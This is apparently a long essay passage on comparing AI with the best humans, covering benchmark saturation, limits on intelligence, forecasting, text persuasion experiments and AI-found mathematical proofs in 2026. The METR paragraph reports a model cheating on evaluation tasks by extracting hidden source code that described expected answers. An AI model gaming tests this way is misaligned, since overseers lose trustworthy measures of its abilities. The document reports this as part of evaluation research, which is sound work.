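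At that point the ARC-AGI-3 scores were a dramatic example of an uneven profile, since the same models answered graduate-level science questions better than most scientists. But the foundation later reported scores of 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July and 63 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in September. The Policy Lab made its estimates for abstract puzzles just before GPT-6 Astra came out, so they may already be too low.

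The scores may have risen rapidly because newer models are better at exploring and learning in general, as the deep view would predict, or because developers trained their models on similar games once they saw the weakness, which would fit the contingent view. We can't tell which explanation is right from the scores alone. Testing models on a new kind of game that nobody had prepared for would be more informative, at least the first time.

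The foundation also measured a second score for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 99.9 per cent instead of 63, using a different harness. A harness is the software around a model that passes information to it, carries out its actions and manages which information stays available to it during a task. The lower score came from a standard harness that the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. The higher score came from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing a long record of past events.

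The news site The Next Web reported this under the headline "OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model". The harness does account for the difference between the two scores, but a harness can't do much without a capable model.

Presentation can also greatly affect scores on simpler tests. When Haznitrama and colleagues had GPT-5 search for hidden tokens using only pictures, it scored 0.63 out of 1 on average. When they added a written description containing only information already in the pictures, it scored 0.99. The model could do the search but had trouble reading the pictures.

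Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because people will use the whole system and its parts may be hard to separate. They admit this is awkward, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Krakauer finds it stranger to take the tools away, and compares that to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write.

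For a comparison with the best humans, testing the whole system seems right if the human also gets suitable tools. But the harness should be general. If engineers study a benchmark and build their solution into the software, a high score reflects the engineers' ability. A useful check is to test whether the same harness still helps on a different kind of task.

Software might also fill the largest gap in GPT-5's profile. If a harness let the model save notes and consult them weeks later, and testers gave this 3 points out of 10 for storing memories, GPT-5's arithmetic mean would rise only from 57 to 60 per cent, but its geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 54.

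## Whether intelligence has a ceiling

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which leaves later models almost no room to score higher, however good they are. Scores can stop rising because the task has a best possible result, because the test has too few hard questions to separate the best systems, or because the systems have reached the highest ability any mind could have. A ceiling in the test doesn't support the view that machines can't go far beyond humans, since someone can write a harder test. That view is right only if the task or ability itself has a ceiling and the best humans are already close to it.

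### Checkers and chess

Checkers has a ceiling that people can almost reach. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that they had solved the game, which has about 5 × 10^20 positions. They computed the correct result for all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer, then searched forward from the opening until they had shown that each side can force at least a draw.

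The checkers program Chinook can now always avoid losing, but it can't beat an opponent who makes no mistakes. Marion Tinsley, the best human player, lost fewer than ten games in his last 45 years. He beat an earlier version of Chinook in 1992 by four wins to two, with 33 draws. A perfect program would be at least as good as Tinsley in every position, but it couldn't be much better than him overall.

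In chess the ceiling is much further above us. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, while the program Stockfish is rated about 3,650 on computer lists. People and programs earn these ratings against different opponents, so the gap is only a rough guide. Taken at face value, it means Carlsen could expect to score a little over one point in 100 games, for example from two or three draws and no wins.

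Chess programs may be approaching the ceiling. When the strongest ones play each other from the normal starting position, nearly every game is a draw, so tournament organisers start them from positions that favour one side. This suggests that chess is also a draw with perfect play, but nobody has proved it, and similar programs may share mistakes that none of them exploits, as happened with the Go program KataGo.

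### Chaos and hard computations

Some things are hard to predict for any mind. In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the present grows exponentially, so that after time t it is the initial error multiplied by e^(λt). The constant λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, gives the rate of growth. A forecast becomes useless when the error reaches the largest size we can tolerate, which happens at

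horizon = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / initial error).

Because of the logarithm, each tenfold gain in precision extends the forecast by the same time, (ln 10)/λ. The astronomer Jacques Laskar found in 1989 that errors in the positions of the inner planets grow about tenfold every 10 million years. If we misjudge the Earth's position today by 15 metres, the error in 100 million years will be 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Measuring a million times more precisely would add only 60 million years to the forecast.

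Weather is harder to predict far ahead, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow faster than errors in large ones. Useful forecasts of day-to-day weather now reach about ten days ahead. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that reducing measurement errors to a tenth of their current size would extend this by at most five days.

Thinking harder doesn't reduce the error in the initial measurements, though a clever machine might design better instruments. It could also avoid the problem by controlling a system instead of predicting it, which often takes much less foresight. Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on its end will be leaning in a minute, but most people can keep one upright on their palm by correcting each wobble as it comes.

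Computational complexity sets another kind of limit. Suppose a driver wants the shortest route through n cities. The fastest known method that always finds it takes roughly 2^n steps, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more cities in the same time. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method works for every case, although they can't prove it. If they are right, a superintelligence couldn't find one either.

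But this limit concerns the worst cases, and real problems are usually easier. In 2006 David Applegate and his colleagues found a route through 85,900 points in a chip-design problem and proved that none was shorter. They could do this because their program exploited structure in the layout. A driver would also be happy with a route 1 per cent longer than the shortest, which is far easier to find.

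These limits apply to people as well, so they give no reason to expect machines to stop at our level. Perfect chess also seems to require an impossible amount of computation, but programs beat us without playing perfectly because they make fewer mistakes than we do.

### Tests that run out of hard questions

A large difference in ability can disappear on an easy test. Suppose one model correctly answers 99 per cent of questions of a certain kind and another answers 99.9 per cent, so that the first makes ten times as many mistakes. On a test of 100 such questions, the weaker model still has a 37 per cent chance of full marks, so the test is saturated.

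When a system's score is close to the maximum, a second measurement can sometimes show further improvement. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra used an average of 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than people did on ARC-AGI-3. It could still reduce that number even though its score can barely rise.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to build a measure that would keep rising as models improve. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people took. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours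 17 minutes. The horizon measures task difficulty by human working time, though GPT-5 itself usually worked several times faster than a person.

When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. For example, a hypothetical model might succeed at 80 per cent of 16-hour tasks, or odds of 4 to 1, with hardly any longer tasks to test it on. Its horizon is the task length at which those odds fall to 1 to 1. If the odds halve each time the length doubles, the horizon is 64 hours. If they fall to a quarter with each doubling, it is 32 hours, and if they fall only by a factor of 1.4, it is about 256 hours. Without longer tasks, METR can't tell how fast the odds fall.

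Other problems appeared in June, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, which it detected more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. By September, METR was testing the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 on just five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model under tight constraints.

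METR released new results on 20 November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse at work that needs judgement. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

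So the horizon on tasks that a computer can mark may be a poor guide to the rest. The technology writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally that horizons on real research work are much shorter than METR's chart implies, and that the gap is widening. METR largely agrees that there is a gap, though not that it is widening. It warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that its horizons are closer to what a new hire could do than to what an experienced employee could.

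Harder tests are still possible. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of demanding work in areas such as chip design, law and biology, on which the best model scored 12 per cent in November. That score leaves plenty of room to measure progress, but it doesn't show that models are worse than the best people, who might also do badly on some of these tasks.

### Whether humans are near the limit of ability

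Kevin Kelly, who denies that minds can be ranked on a single scale, also doubts that any one ability can grow forever. In his essay on The Technium, he observes that temperature, space and speed all seem to be finite, infers that reason is too, and asks what evidence we have that humans aren't already at the limit.

Kelly's argument rules out unlimited intelligence, but superintelligence doesn't require that. A finite limit could still be far above the best human minds. The speed of light is finite, and it is about 24 million times the top speed of the fastest sprinter.

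In a 2017 essay, François Chollet, who later created the ARC tests, argued that an intelligence explosion is implausible because a brain is only one part of what makes a person effective. In his view, the rest comes from bodies, upbringing, tools and other people, so a much better brain in the same surroundings might achieve little more. He pointed out that most people with an exceptionally high IQ don't make great discoveries, but the study of mathematically gifted children found that differences in ability still mattered within the top 1 per cent. A machine would also have our tools and books from the start, so surroundings that let Newton or Einstein do exceptional work needn't hold it back.

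The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor present the most developed version of the sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", and expect economic change to take decades. They also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people assisted by AI. This is true almost by definition if those people may copy the AI's answers.

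*AI as Normal Technology* accepts that machines have surpassed people in chess, but argues that there are few real tasks where human limitations matter as much. In many others, it argues, the remaining errors come from randomness in the world, and trained people already make few avoidable ones. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* criticizes it for treating superintelligence as "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". Only the claim that superintelligence is impossible requires a ceiling on intelligence. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan said the paper's framework still holds unless something like self-improving AI causes a break with the past.

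However, the brain works under restrictions that engineers don't face, as *If Anyone Builds It* also argues. Its size is limited because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Neurons are far slower than electronic components, and their signals travel at no more than about 120 metres a second, whereas signals in chips travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so a 200-megawatt data centre uses as much power as ten million brains.

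More hardware doesn't guarantee more ability. Elephants and sperm whales have bigger brains than ours, and chips do much less computation per watt than neurons do. But physics doesn't seem to limit intelligence to near the human level. A result Rolf Landauer published in 1961 implies that erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so 20 watts could in principle power about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. Common estimates of the brain's computing power are around 10^15 operations a second, though they vary enormously and an operation isn't the same as an erasure.

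Our history is also a reason to doubt that human intelligence is the highest possible. Bostrom suggests that we are probably the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, because our ancestors started one about as soon as they were able to. Recorded history has been too short for evolution to improve our brains much since. It would be a strange coincidence if the intelligence needed to invent writing and farming were also the most that a mind can have.

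I find no comparable argument that people are near the limit of ability in general, but the argument from history doesn't show how near they are in any particular field. Tinsley was near the limit in checkers, and Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that people are near it in some more important fields.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

A machine could be far more capable than any person and still achieve only slightly more. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks how much is gained by adding intelligence when nothing else changes. Economists ask the same question about adding one more worker or machine to a business. Just as an air force with no spare planes gains little from more pilots, a laboratory waiting for cells to grow may gain little from more intelligence.

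He lists several things that can hold intelligence back: the speed of the outside world, missing data, chaotic systems, laws and human habits, and the laws of physics. Kelly makes a stronger claim about data. He calls the belief that thought alone drives progress "thinkism", and says no mind could work out how cells age just by reading everything already published.

Kelly is right that experiments are necessary, but the number needed depends partly on who chooses them. A project with ten rounds of six-month experiments, each followed by six months of thought, would take ten years. A machine that thinks instantly but chooses the same experiments would finish in five. If it also chose well enough to need only three rounds, it would finish in 18 months. The kind of bottleneck that Thorstad describes limits the gains from faster thinking, but better judgement can remove part of that bottleneck.

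Amodei expects something similar over time. Other factors may at first limit what intelligence can achieve, and it may then gradually overcome them, for example by designing faster experiments, though it can never overcome the laws of physics. That seems plausible for biology, but such workarounds can't help in checkers, where a player who no longer makes mistakes gains nothing from extra ability.

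### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor turned their claim about limits into two predictions, one about forecasting and one about persuasion. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if those people work in teams and have simple software. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay on the website LessWrong, lists both predictions among those that events have falsified or soon will.

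Forecasting certainly has a ceiling. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and what happens, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better. If an event's true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

No forecaster can reduce the first part of the expected Brier score. When an event's true probability is 0.7, even a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.21. Someone who says 0.68 has an expected score of 0.2104, and someone who says 0.6 has one of 0.22. The 0.68 forecast is five times closer to the true probability, but the expected scores barely differ. After 50 such questions, the worse forecaster would still be ahead about one time in seven.

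Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, says its AI benchmark avoids saturation because the questions can always get harder. This works only if more skilled forecasters can still do better on the harder questions. Coin tosses are as hard to predict as anything can be, but questions about them would not distinguish good forecasters from bad ones.

Ordinary forecasters are well short of the ceiling. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues of "superforecasters", the most accurate people in forecasting contests. Superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. It is less clear how much better than superforecasters a person or machine could do.

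Machines caught up with the best human forecasters during 2026. In February, Metaculus said that its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. The professionals also stayed ahead in Metaculus's spring tournament, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the best AI systems probably matched superforecasters on its benchmark. On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants.

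The Cup result is less decisive than it sounds, because each season has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, and luck plays a large part in who comes first. In the example above, increasing the number of questions from 50 to 297 would cut the worse forecaster's chance of being ahead from about 14 per cent to just over 1 per cent. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, calls such wins "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests.

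The same writer says an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, and that Preseen's system read election results in Amharic to answer a single question. He thinks AI's judgement is still generally worse than a person's, but that judgement matters less than he used to believe, because people often use it in place of research they don't have time to do.

AI forecasters may also be weaker on less familiar questions, such as conditional ones (for example, how likely a stock market crash would be if a certain party won the election). Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions in a test about a year earlier, and that experts think they still trail the top superforecasters.

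Parity with the best individuals doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully beat trained people. We would expect parity if those people were already near the ceiling. The prediction will look right if AI scores level off at this point, and will have been wrong if AI clearly outperforms teams with ordinary software over several hundred geopolitical questions.

### Persuasion

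The other prediction was that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their self-interest. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on persuasion, from four experiments with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation of about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The partner was either a human or one of several AI models, and nobody told the person which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how much further each group of persuaders moved opinions than the control did.

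| Persuaders | Number | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | – | about 13 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Their coaching consisted of practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. The coaching reduced the AI's lead, measured within each experiment, from 6.0 points to 4.1.

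No individual debater beat the AI either. The highest individual estimate was 4 points below the AI's. These estimates are rough because each debater had only about 20 conversations in the first experiment, but if several people had been much better than the AI, there should have been some sign of it in the results.

The researchers then made the AI match a debater's length and speed, with about 55 words per message and a delay of about 92 seconds. Normally it wrote 294 words almost at once. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37, and across all the groups, those who made more claims persuaded more. The accuracy of the claims made little difference, because people could hardly tell which were true.

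So the AI won through speed, by saying more in the same time. This still counts as outperforming people, who can't type five times as fast. But the debaters managed only about 34 words a minute, and people speak at around 150. In a spoken conversation, where a listener can take in only so much, the AI's lead might be much smaller. The experiment also stopped people from pasting in prepared text, a simple aid that Narayanan and Kapoor would allow them.

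The fourth experiment comes closest to their prediction. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

That difference is large, but the sacrifice involved was very small. The canvassers were also working in text with strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better. Most of the effects also faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human effect was no longer detectable. When people in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers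 had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

The results are strong evidence that trained people are not near the limit of persuasion by text. They are much weaker evidence about whether an AI could talk someone into giving up their savings, and no ethics committee would approve an experiment to test that.

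## Machines and the best scientists and mathematicians

The AI that beat champion debaters won partly by making more claims in the same time. That doesn't help in mathematics, where one false step ruins a proof, yet the case that machines exceed the best human minds is now strongest there. The comparison is harder in science more widely because great scientists do several different things. They solve problems that others have set, they produce results that experts accept as new, and a few choose questions or invent concepts that redirect a field. A machine could be better than everyone at solving problems without ever producing an idea that changes what other people work on.

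### Problems with known answers

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Five human contestants scored 42. The contestants are school pupils, so even a perfect score would only have matched the best teenagers.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath allows a better comparison with professionals. Its hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems with definite answers that a program can check. Published figures for the best score in July 2025 range from about 5 to 6.3 per cent. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives the higher figure, for OpenAI's o4-mini. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38 per cent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. Vellum,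 a software company, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8 per cent.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems with their solutions. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 per cent of those it couldn't, the opposite of what cheating would produce. Errors in the benchmark are a bigger problem for the trend. In June 2026 Epoch revised FrontierMath to deal with errors in 42 per cent of its problems. Earlier models may have lost points for correct answers, so part of the rise could come from the corrections, but errors can't explain most of a climb from 6 to 98 per cent in 14 months.

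The problems come from many branches of mathematics. Probably no living person could solve nearly all of them, though mathematicians collectively score 100 per cent, because someone had to know each answer before it could go into the benchmark.

### Checking a new proof

Open problems test a machine on questions that have no known answer. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. He had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he expected the number to grow only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements with n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. The extra factor, n^0.014, reaches 10 only when there are about 10^71 points, so people were not going to find it by drawing examples.

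noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes how OpenAI sent the proof privately to outside mathematicians. Nine of them wrote a 19-page companion paper, and one, Tim Gowers, called the result "a milestone in AI mathematics". Experts can't give that much attention to hundreds of machine-written proofs.

Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, does most of the work of checking them. A person or a model writes the theorem and every step of the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow from the axioms or from results already proved. A model can therefore try thousands of wrong arguments without anyone having to read them.

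Lean can't check whether the theorem in the code is the one people care about. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If someone left out the word "positive", a model could disprove the statement with 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ, and Lean would accept the disproof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, asks about any machine-written Lean proof: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. Software can answer all but the first, which requires a person who knows the subject.

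Formal proofs are also much longer than human ones. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) explains the "de Bruijn factor", the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. The proof about unit distances ran to 18 pages, and a later version in Lean ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that was not yet in Lean's library. Formal proofs should get shorter as the library grows. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out that later researchers can reuse what earlier ones added.

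### Sixty-eight open problems

AI companies announce the open problems their models solve and rarely say how many they tried. OpenAI's August 2026 announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, is an example. Willison (2026) notes that the company claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten results but gave no figure for problems on which it spent the money without getting a result.

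Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test on a fixed set of problems, so failures can be counted as well as successes. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing 1,217 problems that Erdős posed, picked the 68 he thought hardest and most interesting from the 652 still unsolved. A solution had to be worth a paper in a leading journal. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to submit its proof in Lean. It had no internet access or human help.

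GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets. The total cost was over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five solutions. Success seems to depend more on the problem than on luck. Astra succeeded in 14 of its 20 attempts on the five problems it solved, and in none of its 172 attempts on the others.

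Three per cent is better than it sounds, because few mathematicians would expect to solve even one of these problems in three days. Some solutions may also have gone uncounted because the proofs had to be written in Lean. No person could turn the 18-page unit-distance proof into 1.2 million lines of code for $300.

A list of open problems also favors the machine because it leaves out every problem that people have already solved. The machine can't do worse than people on such a list, since they haven't solved any of it either. Two successes therefore don't show whether machines are simply better or just find different problems easy.

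Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October. OpenAI released many of the solutions at once that month. It used a stronger, unreleased model and wasn't bound by Epoch's spending limit, so the rise from 2 to 17 doesn't measure progress in any one system.

### Navier-Stokes

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether a smooth flow can break down by reaching infinite speed in a finite time is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. A much simpler equation shows the two effects involved. In it, a quantity x grows at the rate x² − x, where x² stands for a flow's tendency to speed itself up and −x for viscosity, the friction that slows it down. If x starts at 0.5, it shrinks toward zero, but if it starts at 2, it becomes infinite after about 0.69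 units of time. Nobody knew whether the speeding up could ever overcome viscosity in the Navier-Stokes equations.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, reported that an internal model had found a fluid vortex that starts from rest, spirals inward and stretches until its speed grows without bound. A force pushes the fluid throughout. An infinite force would make the problem trivial, so the difficulty was to get infinite speed from a force that stays smooth.

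A proof of any one of four statements is enough to solve the official problem. In statements A and B, a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, and in C and D, a fluid can break down under some smooth outside force. OpenAI's system proved C and D, which meets the terms of the problem but leaves A and B open, because a fluid might break down only under an outside force.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can also break down with no force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that the proof depends on a numerical certificate the pair had not yet released. No outsider had checked the claim when Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* appeared.

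Mathematicians generally accept OpenAI's result because its Lean code compiles, but they have learned little from it. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medalist, said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it had been very difficult to extract any understanding from the 166-page paper. The paper may not describe the proof that Lean checked. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the paper and the code don't correspond. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs, which would mean that Lean hasn't checked the one in the paper.

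### The October manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says they contain 706 significant results, while Quanta Magazine, as Torres summarises it, counted 377, most of them from a single prompt.

Many of the results came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that those without could contain errors. Even the Lean proofs need more checks than a successful compilation. Buzzard pointed out on 12 November that nobody had yet run the last two of his tests on many of the October results. It is therefore safe to say that the model produced many new theorems, but their number and quality are still uncertain.

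OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October, including a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The Kakeya conjecture is about rotating an infinitely thin needle in as little space as possible. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a widely held assumption about how slowly algorithms must run on certain hard problems. Disproving it would not by itself make those problems easy, since an algorithm can run faster than exponential time and still be too slow to be practical.

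The other concerned Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. A Millennium Prize problem asks for proofs that the theory is mathematically sound and that it has a "mass gap", meaning it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only the first. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five outside physicists accepted the proof on 10 November, after checking that about a million lines of Lean matched the problem. They didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page version in ordinary language, which OpenAI had not yet released.

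### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, remained open for only ten more days. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the prime numbers to what is now called the Riemann zeta function. He conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every complex number at which the function equals zero has a real part of one half.

If he was right, a simple estimate of the number of primes up to x is off by less than √x × ln(x) / (8π) for any x above 2,657. For x = 10^18, that limit is about 1.65 billion, a tiny fraction of the roughly 25 million billion primes up to x.

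On 20 November Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which he had found with an internal version of Claude. The next day the Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, its library of theorems, certified it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the checks used several independent proof checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. Two comparison tools confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis rather than an easier one. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms.

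The Clay Institute has not decided whether to pay the prize. Its rules require publication, general acceptance and a two-year wait. Its president, Martin Bridson, says in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the rules date from "a pre-AI era". Because the checks were so thorough, most of the remaining doubt is about what the proof means rather than whether it is right.

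Alpöge found this proof together with a machine, Claude. He chose the approach and worked out how to combine two ideas in a simplified version of the problem. Then, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (thezvi) includes long extracts that describe one of Claude's contributions. The argument uses a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested making the chain √X steps long for a sum of length X. Alpöge expected this choice to astonish other mathematicians. He admitted in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had developed.

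The best number theorists had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so Alpöge and Claude together did something no person had managed. It's much less clear what Claude would have done alone. One could test this by giving the same model the problem without Alpöge's approach, provided its training data ended before November 2026. If it found the proof, his guidance wasn't essential, but a single failure would leave the question open.

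Very few people expected this. Understanding AI reports that Terence Tao, one of the best mathematicians alive, had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050, and that superforecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Lucas's argument that no machine can fully match a mathematician never ruled this out, since it concerns special sentences that hardly anyone tries to prove.

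### What mathematicians want from a proof

For most of history, someone had to follow a proof to check it. Lean can check a proof that nobody has followed, so mathematicians can now be certain that a theorem is true without understanding why. If mathematics is the search for true theorems, the machines of late 2026 are better at parts of it than anyone has ever been. But many mathematicians think it is mainly a search for understanding, and a proof that nobody can follow contributes little to that.

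In *After Math*, a post on Tao's blog, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved" in the way that many say chess and Go have been. A chess program can win without an explanation of its moves, but mathematicians use the ideas in one proof to find the next. If they received only certificates that theorems were true, they would know more theorems each year but might not get better at proving new ones.

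Unreadable proofs may be a passing stage. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three results announced that day by how well people had "digested" them. A proof by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu about the Euler equations, which are the Navier-Stokes equations without viscosity, ranked highest. They relied heavily on AI and still produced a proof that people can read. Alpöge also expects others to simplify the Riemann proof a great deal.

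Readability doesn't guarantee correctness either. Also on 20 November, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

### One mathematician or thousands

The Navier-Stokes result is hard to compare with one person's work because about 10,000 AI agents found it together. They worked for 88 hours, exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, the fragments of words that a language model produces. If all 10,000 had worked the whole time, the total would be 880,000 hours, or 440 years for a person who works 2,000 hours a year. The true figure is lower because OpenAI moved agents onto the problem gradually.

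NPR estimates the cost at $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices, enough to pay 60 to 100 mathematicians $100,000 each for a year. The total is $15 million to $20 million when the other problems the agents tried are included. OpenAI's staff also directed the work by telling different groups of agents to try different statements, moving agents to Navier-Stokes after the agents solved the Euler problem, and using software to pass the best ideas between groups.

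So the fair comparison is with a large, well-funded research community, and the machines still do well, because the real community had worked on the problem for about 90 years. A smaller group of nearly 100 agents settled the unforced Euler problem in about 50 hours. Their work totaled at most 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years, which is less time than many people spend on a doctorate.

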